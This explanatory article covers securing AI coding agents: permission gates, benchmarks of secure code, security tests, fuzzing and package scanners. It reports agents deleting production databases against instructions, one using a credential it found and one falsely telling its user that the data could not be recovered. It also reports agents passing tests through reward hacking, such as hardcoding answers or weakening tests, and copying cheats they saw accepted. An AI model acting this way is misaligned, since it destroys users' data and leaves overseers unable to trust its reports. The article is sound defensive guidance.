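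Both companies have published error rates, and two outside research groups have tested the products. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a shared system. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to compare Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

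| Evaluation | Cases | Bad actions let through | Acceptable actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent going too far; 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, auto mode | The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent going too far; real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
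| Ji and colleagues, auto mode | 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, three products | 360 actions on ambiguous tasks | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% |

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The companies' figures differ from the outside ones mostly because they are based on different cases. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous whoever asked for it, but whether an agent may cancel a particular job depends on what the user meant. Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

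In the same test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. Skipping the check is reasonable for source code, which a team can restore from the repository, but less so for a file that controls a running service. The model also let through 70.3% of the unauthorized actions that it did check.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that the misses were mainly due to unstated rules. Of the 143 unauthorized actions in their test, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say that other people's files were off limits. A careful person with the same information might have approved many of these actions too.

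The researchers then added a sentence to the request stating its limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions. The checking models had let through between 67% and 92% of the 132 actions, but with the added sentence they let through between 8% and 26%. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger checking model brought no real improvement. When the request stated the limits, the agents themselves proposed no unauthorized action in 384 new runs.

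These results are the best case, because the researchers derived a complete set of limits from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user will forget some. Still, a sentence such as "change only the test database, and delete only invoices you created" takes seconds to write and helps both the agent and the checking model.

Automatic approval is clearly safer for people who click through approval requests or have switched them off. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably less safe for someone who reads every request carefully, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

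### Two deleted databases

A team can keep the agent away from real customer data by giving it a test database and storing the production password only on the server that runs the shop. If the agent has to investigate a problem in the real data, a read-only account will prevent deletions, though not leaks. These measures don't delay individual actions, but the team has to create realistic test data and have someone apply structural changes to the production database. The separation fails if the agent can access a credential for the production system.

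Replit, a service for building and hosting applications with an agent, didn't have this separation in July 2025. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an application there and had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records, according to Qu and colleagues. It also wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a separate staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. On April 24, 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't work. It found another credential on the developer's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company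 database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours. Written instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains why one request was enough. The credential gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered credentials for a single project or environment, but its setup process didn't make the choice clear. The agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately rather than after 48 hours, as they did on the website.

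| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits in place | An instruction to change nothing | An instruction against destructive commands; a separate staging environment |
| Limits missing | Separate development and production databases | A credential restricted to staging; a delay or confirmation before deletion |
| Changes afterwards | Replit began separating the databases automatically and announced a mode for planning without changing code | Railway now delays deletions through the programming interface by 48 hours, including those of backups |

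Asking a person to approve the command might not have saved PocketOS. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, without the word "production", so a person in a hurry could easily have taken it for part of the staging task. A sandbox that blocked connections to Railway would have stopped the command even if nobody understood it.

The two companies' accounts of the backups differ. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder of PocketOS as saying that the backups were on the same volume as the live data and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site. Railway recovered the data. It makes sense for a team to keep a backup that the agent's credentials can't delete, and to practise restoring it, so that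 the team doesn't have to find out during an outage whether its provider has other copies.

The 48-hour delay works for any mistaken deletion, whether a person or an agent made it. Zhong and colleagues applied the same idea to a developer's own files with YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The designers of YoloFS ran these tests themselves, and 11 tasks is a small sample. A delay can't undo a leak, so passwords and customer data still have to stay where the agent can't read them.

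## Using tests to accept or reject the agent's code

Permissions protect files and databases while the agent works, but even an agent in the strictest sandbox can write an invoice page that doesn't check whether the user owns the invoice. A test can catch the missing check if someone has written one for it, but most tests in an ordinary project have a different purpose.

A functional test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In an online shop, for example, the test might sign in as a customer, download an invoice and check the total. If the test fails, the agent revises its code, and the failure can block the merge.

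These tests check that the program does what it should for people who use it as intended. They don't rule out vulnerabilities, which are other things the program allows. For example, a page that lets customers download their own invoices passes every test of that feature even if it also lets them download other customers' invoices.

### Two lines in the Vyper compiler

Vyper is a programming language for contracts that run on a blockchain. Its compiler, which translates those contracts into a form the blockchain can run, once had a flaw known as CVE-2023-31146. A Vyper program stores a list of variable size as a length followed by the items. Before reading an item, the program compares its position with the length and stops if there is no such item. The flaw appeared when a program built a list from the list's own items, because the compiler stored the new length before copying them:

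```
list = [7]                   // one item
list = [list[0], list[1]]    // list[1] doesn't exist, so the program should stop

Correct order   1. copy the items      list[1] fails the length check; stop
                2. store the length    never reached

Flawed order    1. store the length    the list now seems to have two items
                2. copy the items      list[1] passes the check, and whatever

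was in memory there enters the list
```

The fix was to store the length last. Haynes points out that anyone could swap the two lines back and every functional test in the project would still pass. Both orders give the same result when the items exist, and people rarely write an ordinary test that reads an item the list doesn't have.

### How SusVibes builds its hidden tests

Measuring how often agents write code like this requires tasks with separate tests for function and security. Zhao and colleagues built the SusVibes benchmark from about 20,000 records of past security fixes. About 2,000 of the fixes were in Python projects, and about 450 of those used a recent enough version of Python and changed the project's tests along with the code. The tests that came with a fix usually check for the flaw it repaired.

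The researchers turned each fix into a task as follows:

1. They went back to the version of the project just before the fix, which still had the flaw.
2. An agent deleted the feature that contained the flaw, along with enough surrounding code to leave a coherent gap.
3. A second agent wrote a feature request from the deleted code, without mentioning security.
4. A third agent went through the repaired code line by line to see whether the request gave a reason for each line. If it didn't, the process started again with a larger deletion.
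5. The tests from the fix became the hidden security tests, and the older tests became the functional tests.

They then ran both sets of tests on three versions of the project and kept the task only if the results came out like this:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Feature with the old flaw | Pass | Fail |
| Feature after the fix | Pass | Pass |

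The middle row ensures that a working solution can fail on security. After this step, 200 tasks remained. A security test can still be unfair if it accepts only the original developer's solution, for example by expecting a particular function name. Five software engineers therefore read all the security tests. They judged that 6.5% were tied to the original solution and that another 44.0% had a sound aim but were likely to reject some secure alternatives. They rewrote the tests they could, which left 186 tasks.

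The average task has 66.9 functional tests and only 3.5 security tests. On average, its project has about 236,000 lines of code, and the original feature took 175 lines. Zhao and colleagues removed each project's Git history so that an agent couldn't look up the earlier code.

### Twelve combinations of model and harness

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from 2025 in three harnesses. Every prompt included a short reminder to follow good security practice.

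| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | 57.0% / 11.8% | 37.1% / 12.9% | 21.5% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 53.2% / 11.8% | 50.5% / 10.8% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 19.9% / 8.1% |
| Claude Code | 41.4% / 5.9% | 34.9% / 6.5% | 40.3% / 8.6% | 12.9% / 3.8% |

*Functional pass rate / secure pass rate.*

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest functional pass rate. Of its 186 solutions, 106 worked, and 22 of those were also secure. A team that merged everything that passed the functional tests would have merged 84 features with a known type of vulnerability. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest secure pass rate, but its 12.9% is only two solutions more than Claude Sonnet 4's 11.8%.

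Zhao and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Pro the most secure model because, on the tasks that all four models solved, 30.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 to 37 tasks in each harness, so the difference amounts to a few solutions.

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when the original feature was spread over several files. It produced 87 working solutions to the 130 tasks where the feature was in one file, and 20 were secure. When the feature was in two or more files, 19 of 56 solutions worked and two were secure. The number of secure solutions is very small, but the pattern deserves attention because most agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub change more than one file.

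All the tasks are in Python, so the results may not carry over to other languages.

### Scores since the start of 2026

Endor Labs runs newer models on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. In its June 2026 ranking, the 13 combinations of agent and model from February and March had a median secure pass rate of 9.5%. The best of them, Codex with GPT-5.4, reached 21.8%.

| Date | Harness and model | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate |
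| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% |
| March 2026 | Cursor, Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| June 2026 | Cursor, Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29% |
| September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4%, later 36.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% |

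Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 passed the functional tests equally often in Cursor, so a buyer who compared them on those tests alone would not have seen that GPT-5.5 produced more than twice as many secure solutions.

In Claude Code, the secure pass rate more than tripled between Opus 4.6 in March and Fable 5.1 in September. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Codex gained 14 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the largest gain for that harness so far. Astra averaged 16.8 minutes per task, compared with 9.5 for Fable 5.1, and hit the one-hour limit on 29 tasks.

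In the newest result, Endor Labs found Fable 5.2 no more secure than Fable 5.1, but 72% cheaper and much faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per task instead of 7.2. Cheap attempts help a team that has good security tests, because it can reject a flawed solution and ask for another. Without such tests, it just gets more code of the same quality. Endor Labs doesn't appear to have published a score for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model.

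### One model in two harnesses

In June 2026, Fable 5 had a secure pass rate of 19.0% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. The same model wrote both sets of solutions, so Compagna compared them to find out what the harness had changed.

On 25 of the tasks, only Cursor produced a working and secure solution. On 13 of those, Claude Code's solution also worked but contained the flaw. On three other tasks, both solutions worked but only Claude Code's was secure. Where Claude Code's working solution was the insecure one, it had usually guarded against the right type of attack but left a gap. In the website system Wagtail, for example, Cursor's version escaped the help text next to a form field before displaying it, while Claude Code's inserted the text into the page unescaped, so an editor could plant a script there.

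Another task came from LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Users name the files they want, and the code must limit them to files inside one folder. In both Cursor and Claude Code, Fable 5 wrote a function to check this and used it for reading, writing and deleting files, but only the Cursor version also used it for listing them.

Fable 5's first draft in Claude Code had included that check. The harness blocked the save because the agent hadn't yet read the file it was about to overwrite. When the agent rewrote the file, it left out the check. The omission looks almost harmless in this case, since a request to list a forbidden folder found no matches. The hidden test still marked the code as insecure, so failing a security test doesn't always mean the code has a serious vulnerability.

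The comparison is limited because each combination had only one attempt per task, and Cursor served Fable 5 sometimes with extended reasoning and sometimes without it that week. Endor Labs' *Sonnet 5 vs Fable 5* reports that frequent timeouts put Cursor behind when the model was Sonnet 5. A team should therefore test the harness it uses.

### The study that Checkmarx funded

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organization, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks. Some came from SusVibes and some from CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short code snippets. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, paid for the study. According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, Kabanov's organization kept full control over the design and conclusions.

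Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, but only 24% to 36% of their answers were both correct and secure. Checkmarx describes the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, which would put the secure pass rate between 20% and 34%. Endor Labs' scores for the same four models were lower still, at 14.5% to 24.0%. The short snippets in Kabanov's mix and Endor Labs' removal of recalled fixes could both contribute to that gap.

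An earlier generation of models completed 44% to 61% of tasks correctly, so models have quickly become better at writing working code. In one of the tests, the model that wrote the most correct code also wrote the least secure code.

Kabanov also tried several ways to improve the results:

| Method | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Tell the model to follow security best practice | 1 to 8 points better on repository tasks |
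| Ask for more reasoning | No gain in security; half as many working solutions |
| Require a threat model before the code | 43% to 49% correct and secure |
| Threat model, then a security review of the code | 47% to 56% correct and secure |

A threat model is a list of who might attack the feature and how. Writing one first helped far more than a general reminder, although in several cases the exact defence appeared in the AI model's notes but not in its code. The two extra steps together used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. That may still be cheap, since Fable 5.1's run on Endor Labs' 200 tasks cost $672, or $3.36 per task, and five times that is about $17.

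Even with planning and review, roughly half of the tasks ended without a solution that was both correct and secure. These steps make a secure solution more likely, but a team still needs tests that fail when the code isn't secure.

### A security test for the invoice page

An authorization test checks who may do what. For the invoice page it needs two customers, because the flaw only shows when one asks for something that belongs to the other:

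1. Create two customers, Anna and Ben, in the test database, and an invoice for Anna that contains an unusual word.
2. Sign in as Anna through the real login, request the invoice and check that the word is there.
3. Sign in as Ben, request the same address, and check that the server refuses and that the word appears nowhere in its reply.
4. Sign out and request the address once more, with the same expectation.
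5. Delete the ownership check from a copy of the code and run the test again. It should now fail.

```
invoice = new_invoice(owner = anna, text = "marzipan")

expect get(invoice.address, as = anna) contains "marzipan"

for visitor in [ben, nobody]:
    reply = get(invoice.address, as = visitor)
    expect reply.status is 403 or 404
    expect reply does not contain "marzipan"
```

Step 2 is needed because a page that denies access to everyone would pass the other steps. Step 3 checks the content as well as the status code because a badly written page can return a refusal code and still include the invoice in the response. Step 5 applies the rule SusVibes used for its own tests, which is to trust a security test only after seeing it fail on the vulnerable version.

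Each such test protects only one address. The shop may also send invoices through a mobile app, a monthly export and a "resend by email" button, each of which needs its own test. It takes less work to keep a table of who may use each address in the application. A single test can then go through the server's list of addresses, try each one as every type of visitor, check the results against the table, and fail if an address is missing from it. In the audit of live applications, the agent on one project added a key check to the new addresses but left 11 others open. A test like this would have reported all 11, and it would also catch any page added later without an entry in the table.

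### Hostile input and fuzzing

Authorization tests use ordinary requests from the wrong person. Other flaws need input that no honest user would type. Zhao and colleagues give several examples from SusVibes in which the agent's code worked and was insecure, and Compagna describes a similar flaw in the library html-sanitizer, which removes dangerous code from web text. For each of them a short test would be enough:

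| Feature | Hostile input | What the test should expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buildbot sends a user to another page after logout | An address with a line break, followed by a command to set a cookie | The browser receives no extra cookie |
| Wagtail stores a link that an editor typed | A link that starts with `javascript:` | The published page contains no such link |
| aiohttp-session restores a login from a cookie | A genuine cookie past its expiry date | The visitor is signed out |
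| html-sanitizer cleans text | A script tag written with full-width brackets (＜ and ＞) | The cleaned text contains no working script tag |

The last one resembles the Vyper flaw. The old code cleaned the text before converting unusual characters into standard ones, so the conversion turned the harmless full-width brackets into a working script tag. The code should convert first and clean afterwards, though both orders give the same result for normal text.

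A team can collect inputs like these in one list and run them against every field that accepts text. It should also add a test whenever it fixes a vulnerability, as the projects SusVibes draws on did. Otherwise an agent that later rewrites the feature can reintroduce the flaw without any test failing.

Fuzzing runs the code on large amounts of generated input. A fuzzer starts with a few valid examples and changes them at random. When a changed input reaches a part of the code that earlier inputs hadn't, the fuzzer keeps that input and makes more changes to it. It can try millions of inputs overnight, including combinations a person probably wouldn't think to test.

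The fuzzer needs a way to recognize a failure. In a C program, it can look for a crash or a forbidden memory access, which is how the OSS-Fuzz service found many of the vulnerabilities that SecureVibeBench later used. An online shop that sends the wrong invoice doesn't crash, so someone has to state a rule that must always hold, such as "no reply contains the name of a customer other than the one signed in". The fuzzer can then test that rule with random customers, invoice numbers and sequences of requests. For a compiler such as Vyper's, the rule could be that the compiled program gives the same answer as a slow, simple interpreter that checks every read.

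Fuzzing takes a lot of computing time, so it may need to run nightly rather than on each pull request. If the rule it checks is too weak, a night without failures is little evidence that the code is correct. Timing flaws, like the one in Django's password check, are hard to catch with any of these tests because the code still returns the correct reply.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

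The invoice test is short, and an agent can write it in seconds. It is less clear whether agents that write their own security tests produce safer code, and the available evidence is indirect.

Compagna describes three tasks that only Claude Code with Fable 5.1 had solved securely by September 2026, and the agent tested heavily in all of them. For the Vyper task it ran 64 commands, many of them tests, including the project's fuzzing suite. For html-sanitizer it rebuilt a method of about 300 lines piece by piece and ran the 34 functional tests after each piece. In Home Assistant, a system for controlling household devices, it had to restore an error log page. It wrote a temporary test for unusual cases and compared the program's behaviour before and after its change.

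But the Home Assistant flaw was that anyone on the network could read the log, and the agent dealt with that before it ran its tests. While reading the code, 15 turns before its first edit, it noticed that files served the old way skip the login check, and it chose a different way. The three cases were also picked because they were successes. Nobody reports how often the agent tested just as thoroughly and still left the flaw in.

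The gains may be limited, because an agent that doesn't think of Ben while writing the page probably won't think of him while writing the tests. Its tests will then confirm the code it has already written. In the replay of past vulnerabilities, asking the agent to review its own changes didn't help with unstated requirements. Kabanov's threat models did help, which suggests that the agent should list possible attacks before it writes any code, then write the tests from that list.

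It is sensible for a person to decide who may open what, and for the agent to turn those decisions into tests. Instead of reading every line of the tests, the person can remove the access controls and confirm that the tests fail, which is a quicker and better check.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

When a test decides whether the agent has finished, the agent may pass it by reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results during training. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers must design training tasks carefully, or models settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

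The agent might write the expected answers directly into the code, weaken a test or switch it off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists writing answers into the code among the forms of cheating that others have documented, though it uses "cheating" without implying that the model means to deceive. On the invoice page, a line that refuses any customer called Ben would pass the test above but would not stop customers with other names.

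The best current figures on how often agents cheat to complete an ordinary task come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests agents in 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
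| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model clearly matters more here than it does for the secure pass rate. But the percentages cover more than tests, so 0.8% isn't the probability that Astra will game a particular test suite. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

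Agents can cheat at much higher rates when their instructions invite it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which is almost exactly what many teams tell their agents, 33% cheated in the first round.

The agents in these experiments could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen one cheated, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. A team that runs several agents on one project should therefore refuse to merge a cheat and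 also delete it from the agents' shared notes and branches.

User complaints are a poor measure of how often agents tamper with tests in daily work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public, unverified reports of agents misbehaving, and only 45 concern tampering with tests. But people report what they notice, and they have little reason to look for tampering when the tests pass.

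### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the tests can make any code pass, even if it isn't trying to cheat. If the invoice test fails because Ben receives a refusal page in an unexpected format, the agent may treat the test as out of date and remove the failing line, and the pull request will look like routine maintenance. The test may really be out of date, but telling requires someone who knows what the shop has promised its customers, so that person should approve any change to an existing security test before it is accepted.

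The gate should run its own copy of the tests, stored where the agent's account can't change them, rather than the copy in the pull request. The same protection has to cover the settings that determine which tests run, because skipping a test has the same effect as deleting it. The agent can still add its own tests in a separate folder.

Hiding some tests from the agent and generating new names and numbers for each run also helps. Code that blocks only a customer named Ben then fails when the test names that customer Carla. The agent gets less help from a failure it can't inspect, but the gate can report which rule the code broke, such as "a customer opened another customer's invoice", without showing the test input.

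## Scanners and policy checks that can block a change

Scanners take less preparation than tests, which run the program and so need someone to think of the right request or input first. Scanners examine the code, the packages it uses and the files around it for known signs of trouble, often within minutes, and a team can block changes that they flag.

| Check | What it examines | Example of a finding |
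| --- | --- | --- |
| Static analysis | The source code | A visitor's text goes straight into a database query |
| Secret scanning | Changed files and the repository's history | An access key in the code |
| Dependency check | The list of outside packages | A package with a known vulnerability, or one that doesn't exist |
| Configuration and packaging check | Build settings, server settings and the finished package | A debugging file that contains the original source code |
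| Policy as code (the organization's own rules, written as programs) | Anything a program can inspect | A customer page that never calls the company's ownership function |

### Following a visitor's text through the code

The simplest scanners look for dangerous operations wherever they occur. Bandit, a scanner for Python, converts a program into a tree of its statements and compares the tree with a set of rules. Semgrep uses rules that resemble the code they match. Either can report a call to `eval`, which runs text as a program, even if the text comes from a settings file that no attacker can change.

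CodeQL and similar tools also store how data moves through the program, including from one function to another. Suppose the shop adds a search box for invoices:

```
text = request["search"]                                        source
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE title = '" + text + "'"
database.run(query)                                             sink
```

The analysis marks the visitor's text as untrusted at the source, where it enters the program, and also marks everything the program builds from it. If marked text reaches a sink, an operation where it could do harm, the tool reports a finding. It reports nothing if the program sends the text separately from the query.

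These tools catch some kinds of flaw far more often than others. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, tested Snyk Code, a scanner sold by their employer, on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. All 108 let an attacker's input reach a dangerous operation, the kind of flaw data-flow analysis is designed to find. Snyk Code located 89 of the 108 (82%) and took eight minutes to scan all 20 applications.

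*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested Semgrep and Bandit on answers to SecEvalPlus, a set of Python tasks where many of the flaws have no recognizable pattern. Depending on the model, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed a security test, and the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of those failures. Scanners and flaws both vary, but a team can't assume that code is secure because a scan finds nothing.

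### Why the missing ownership check escapes

The invoice page passes the visitor's invoice number from the browser to the database by design, and a scanner that reported every such lookup would report nearly every page in the shop. The flaw is a missing ownership check, and *SPLASH* (2026) notes that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. To detect it, the scanner would need to identify which comparison counts as an ownership check and confirm that no other part of the application, such as a row-level security rule in the database, already enforces ownership.

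The company can supply that information in a rule of its own:

```
where     any file in pages/
if        the code calls find_invoice or find_receipt
require   a call to require_owner on the result before sending anything
else      block the merge: "Check who owns this record."
```

This rule catches a page where the agent forgot the check, but not a mistake inside `require_owner`, so the test with two customers is still necessary. It also misses a page that reads the invoice table directly, unless a second rule forbids that.

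Agents often left out such checks in a study by DryRun Security, which sells code scanning. Three agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each built two applications, one pull request at a time, from prompts that gave no security guidance. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, DryRun's own review agent reported 143 issues and found at least one in 26 of the 30 pull requests (87%).

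The count of 143 may include repeats and issues that the agents later repaired. The final scans of the six applications listed 53 issues, and one of the two starting projects already had nine before the agents began. DryRun also benefits from a high count, and no one has reported checking how many of the issues an attacker could exploit.

The kinds of flaw are more informative than the total. In every version of one application, a multiplayer game, the agent checked logins for ordinary requests but not for WebSockets, connections that stay open during play. Every codebase also contained code to limit repeated requests, such as password guesses, but no agent had connected it to the application. A pattern scanner would miss both mistakes, because the code that is there looks correct. Most of the serious flaws in the finished games came from one pull request, which added player logins and saved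 games.

### Passwords and access keys

A secret scanner searches files for text that looks like a credential. Many services give their keys a fixed prefix or a checksum, which makes them easy to recognize. Ordinary passwords have neither, so the scanner relies on how random the text looks and what surrounds it, which causes more false alarms.

In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, found a secret in 3.2% of public GitHub commits from 2025 that named Claude Code as co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits that year. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 in December, about the same as the human rate.

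A yearly average of 3.2% can't be higher than the worst month, which was 3.1%, so GitGuardian must have calculated the two figures differently. From April, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as human ones on average, so the gap per line was probably small. People who use Claude Code may also build more applications that need keys. So the comparison is weak evidence that the agent handled keys worse than people do, and the data end before the current models were released.

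A secret scanner is most useful before a commit leaves the developer's machine. After a key becomes public, its owner has to revoke it, and many owners don't. GitGuardian retested keys that had worked when they leaked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026.

### Packages that don't exist

Most applications use packages, ready-made code that other people publish in registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A dependency check compares each package's name and version with lists of known vulnerabilities and malware. It can also require exact versions, because an installation without them may bring in a new release from the package's owner or from someone who has taken over the owner's account.

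Agents sometimes request a package that has never existed. A model generates a package name by predicting likely text, and a likely name can be wrong. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests two reasons why different models invent the same names. First, tutorials often call a package by an informal name or by the name programs use to load it, such as `yaml` for the Python package PyYAML. Second, models extend naming conventions too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has a module called `@ember/service`, which looks like a separate package but comes with Ember itself.

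If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and does no damage. But an attacker can generate code with the same models, collect the nonexistent package names that appear in it, and register malicious packages under those names. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. The next agent that generates one of those names then installs the attacker's code without an error message. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

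Churilov gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November:

| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
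| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate per answer partly because it refused or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. A 2024 study with the same prompts found average rates of 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model here has therefore caught up with the commercial ones, which have improved little. The November figures replace Churilov's earlier range of 4.62% to 6.10%, which included some correct names. The models answered without tools, and an agent that looks up packages before installing them might do better.

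All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers don't yet seem to exploit this widely. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that had contained malware before the registries removed it.

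Confirming that a package exists is not enough, because slopsquatting works by making it exist. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer were already on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A safer check has a rule for unfamiliar packages too:

```
for each package that the change adds:
    not in the registry                       block
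    on a list of known malware                block
    not on the company's approved list        hold until a person approves it
```

This check has to run before installation, since a malicious package can run its own code while it installs. A check on the pull request protects customers, but it comes too late for the machine where the agent worked. The company can limit the agent to an internal copy of the registry that contains only approved packages.

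### Checking what the team is about to publish

VibeGuard, which Xie wrote after the leak of Claude Code's source, checks a finished build with five scanners:

| Scanner | What it looks for |
| --- | --- |
| Files | Private keys, password files, editor settings and suspiciously large files |
| Packaging settings | Missing rules about which files to include or leave out |
| Source maps | Debugging files that contain the original code |
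| Secrets | Common types of keys, except obvious placeholders |
| Dependencies | Loose version numbers, missing version records and scripts that run during installation |

Much of this is checking that something is absent from the package. Xie argues that agents often get this wrong because people ask them to add things and rarely ask them to leave anything out. An agent that turns on source maps for debugging has done what the user wanted, and the published program works.

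VibeGuard then applies a policy to the findings. The default policy blocks publication if there are any critical or high findings, or more than five medium ones. The strict policy allows nothing above an informational note, while the permissive one allows up to three high and ten medium findings. Regardless of these counts, a hard block stops a release by default if it contains even one source map with the original code.

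In the test on eight artificial projects, VibeGuard detected all 17 planted categories of problem and raised two false alarms, both about missing exclusion rules. On a replica of the Claude Code package, it reported ten findings, two of them critical. All three policies made the right decision on every project, so a team cannot use this test to choose between them.

Ordinary scanners also check some configuration. *SWE-chat* (2026) used Semgrep to look for flaws that agents introduced while working with real users, and a single configuration rule accounted for 33% of the findings. The rule flags projects that use a tag to refer to an outside build step in GitHub Actions, a service that runs builds and tests. The step's owner can later move the tag to different code. Referring to an exact commit removes this risk, and a program can make that change automatically.

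### Sending findings back to the agent

A scanner's finding is more useful if the agent can fix the flaw before anyone else spends time on it. In a typical loop, the scanner sends the agent the line number, the rule and an explanation. The agent edits the code, and the scanner and the functional tests run again. After a fixed number of failed rounds, a person takes over.

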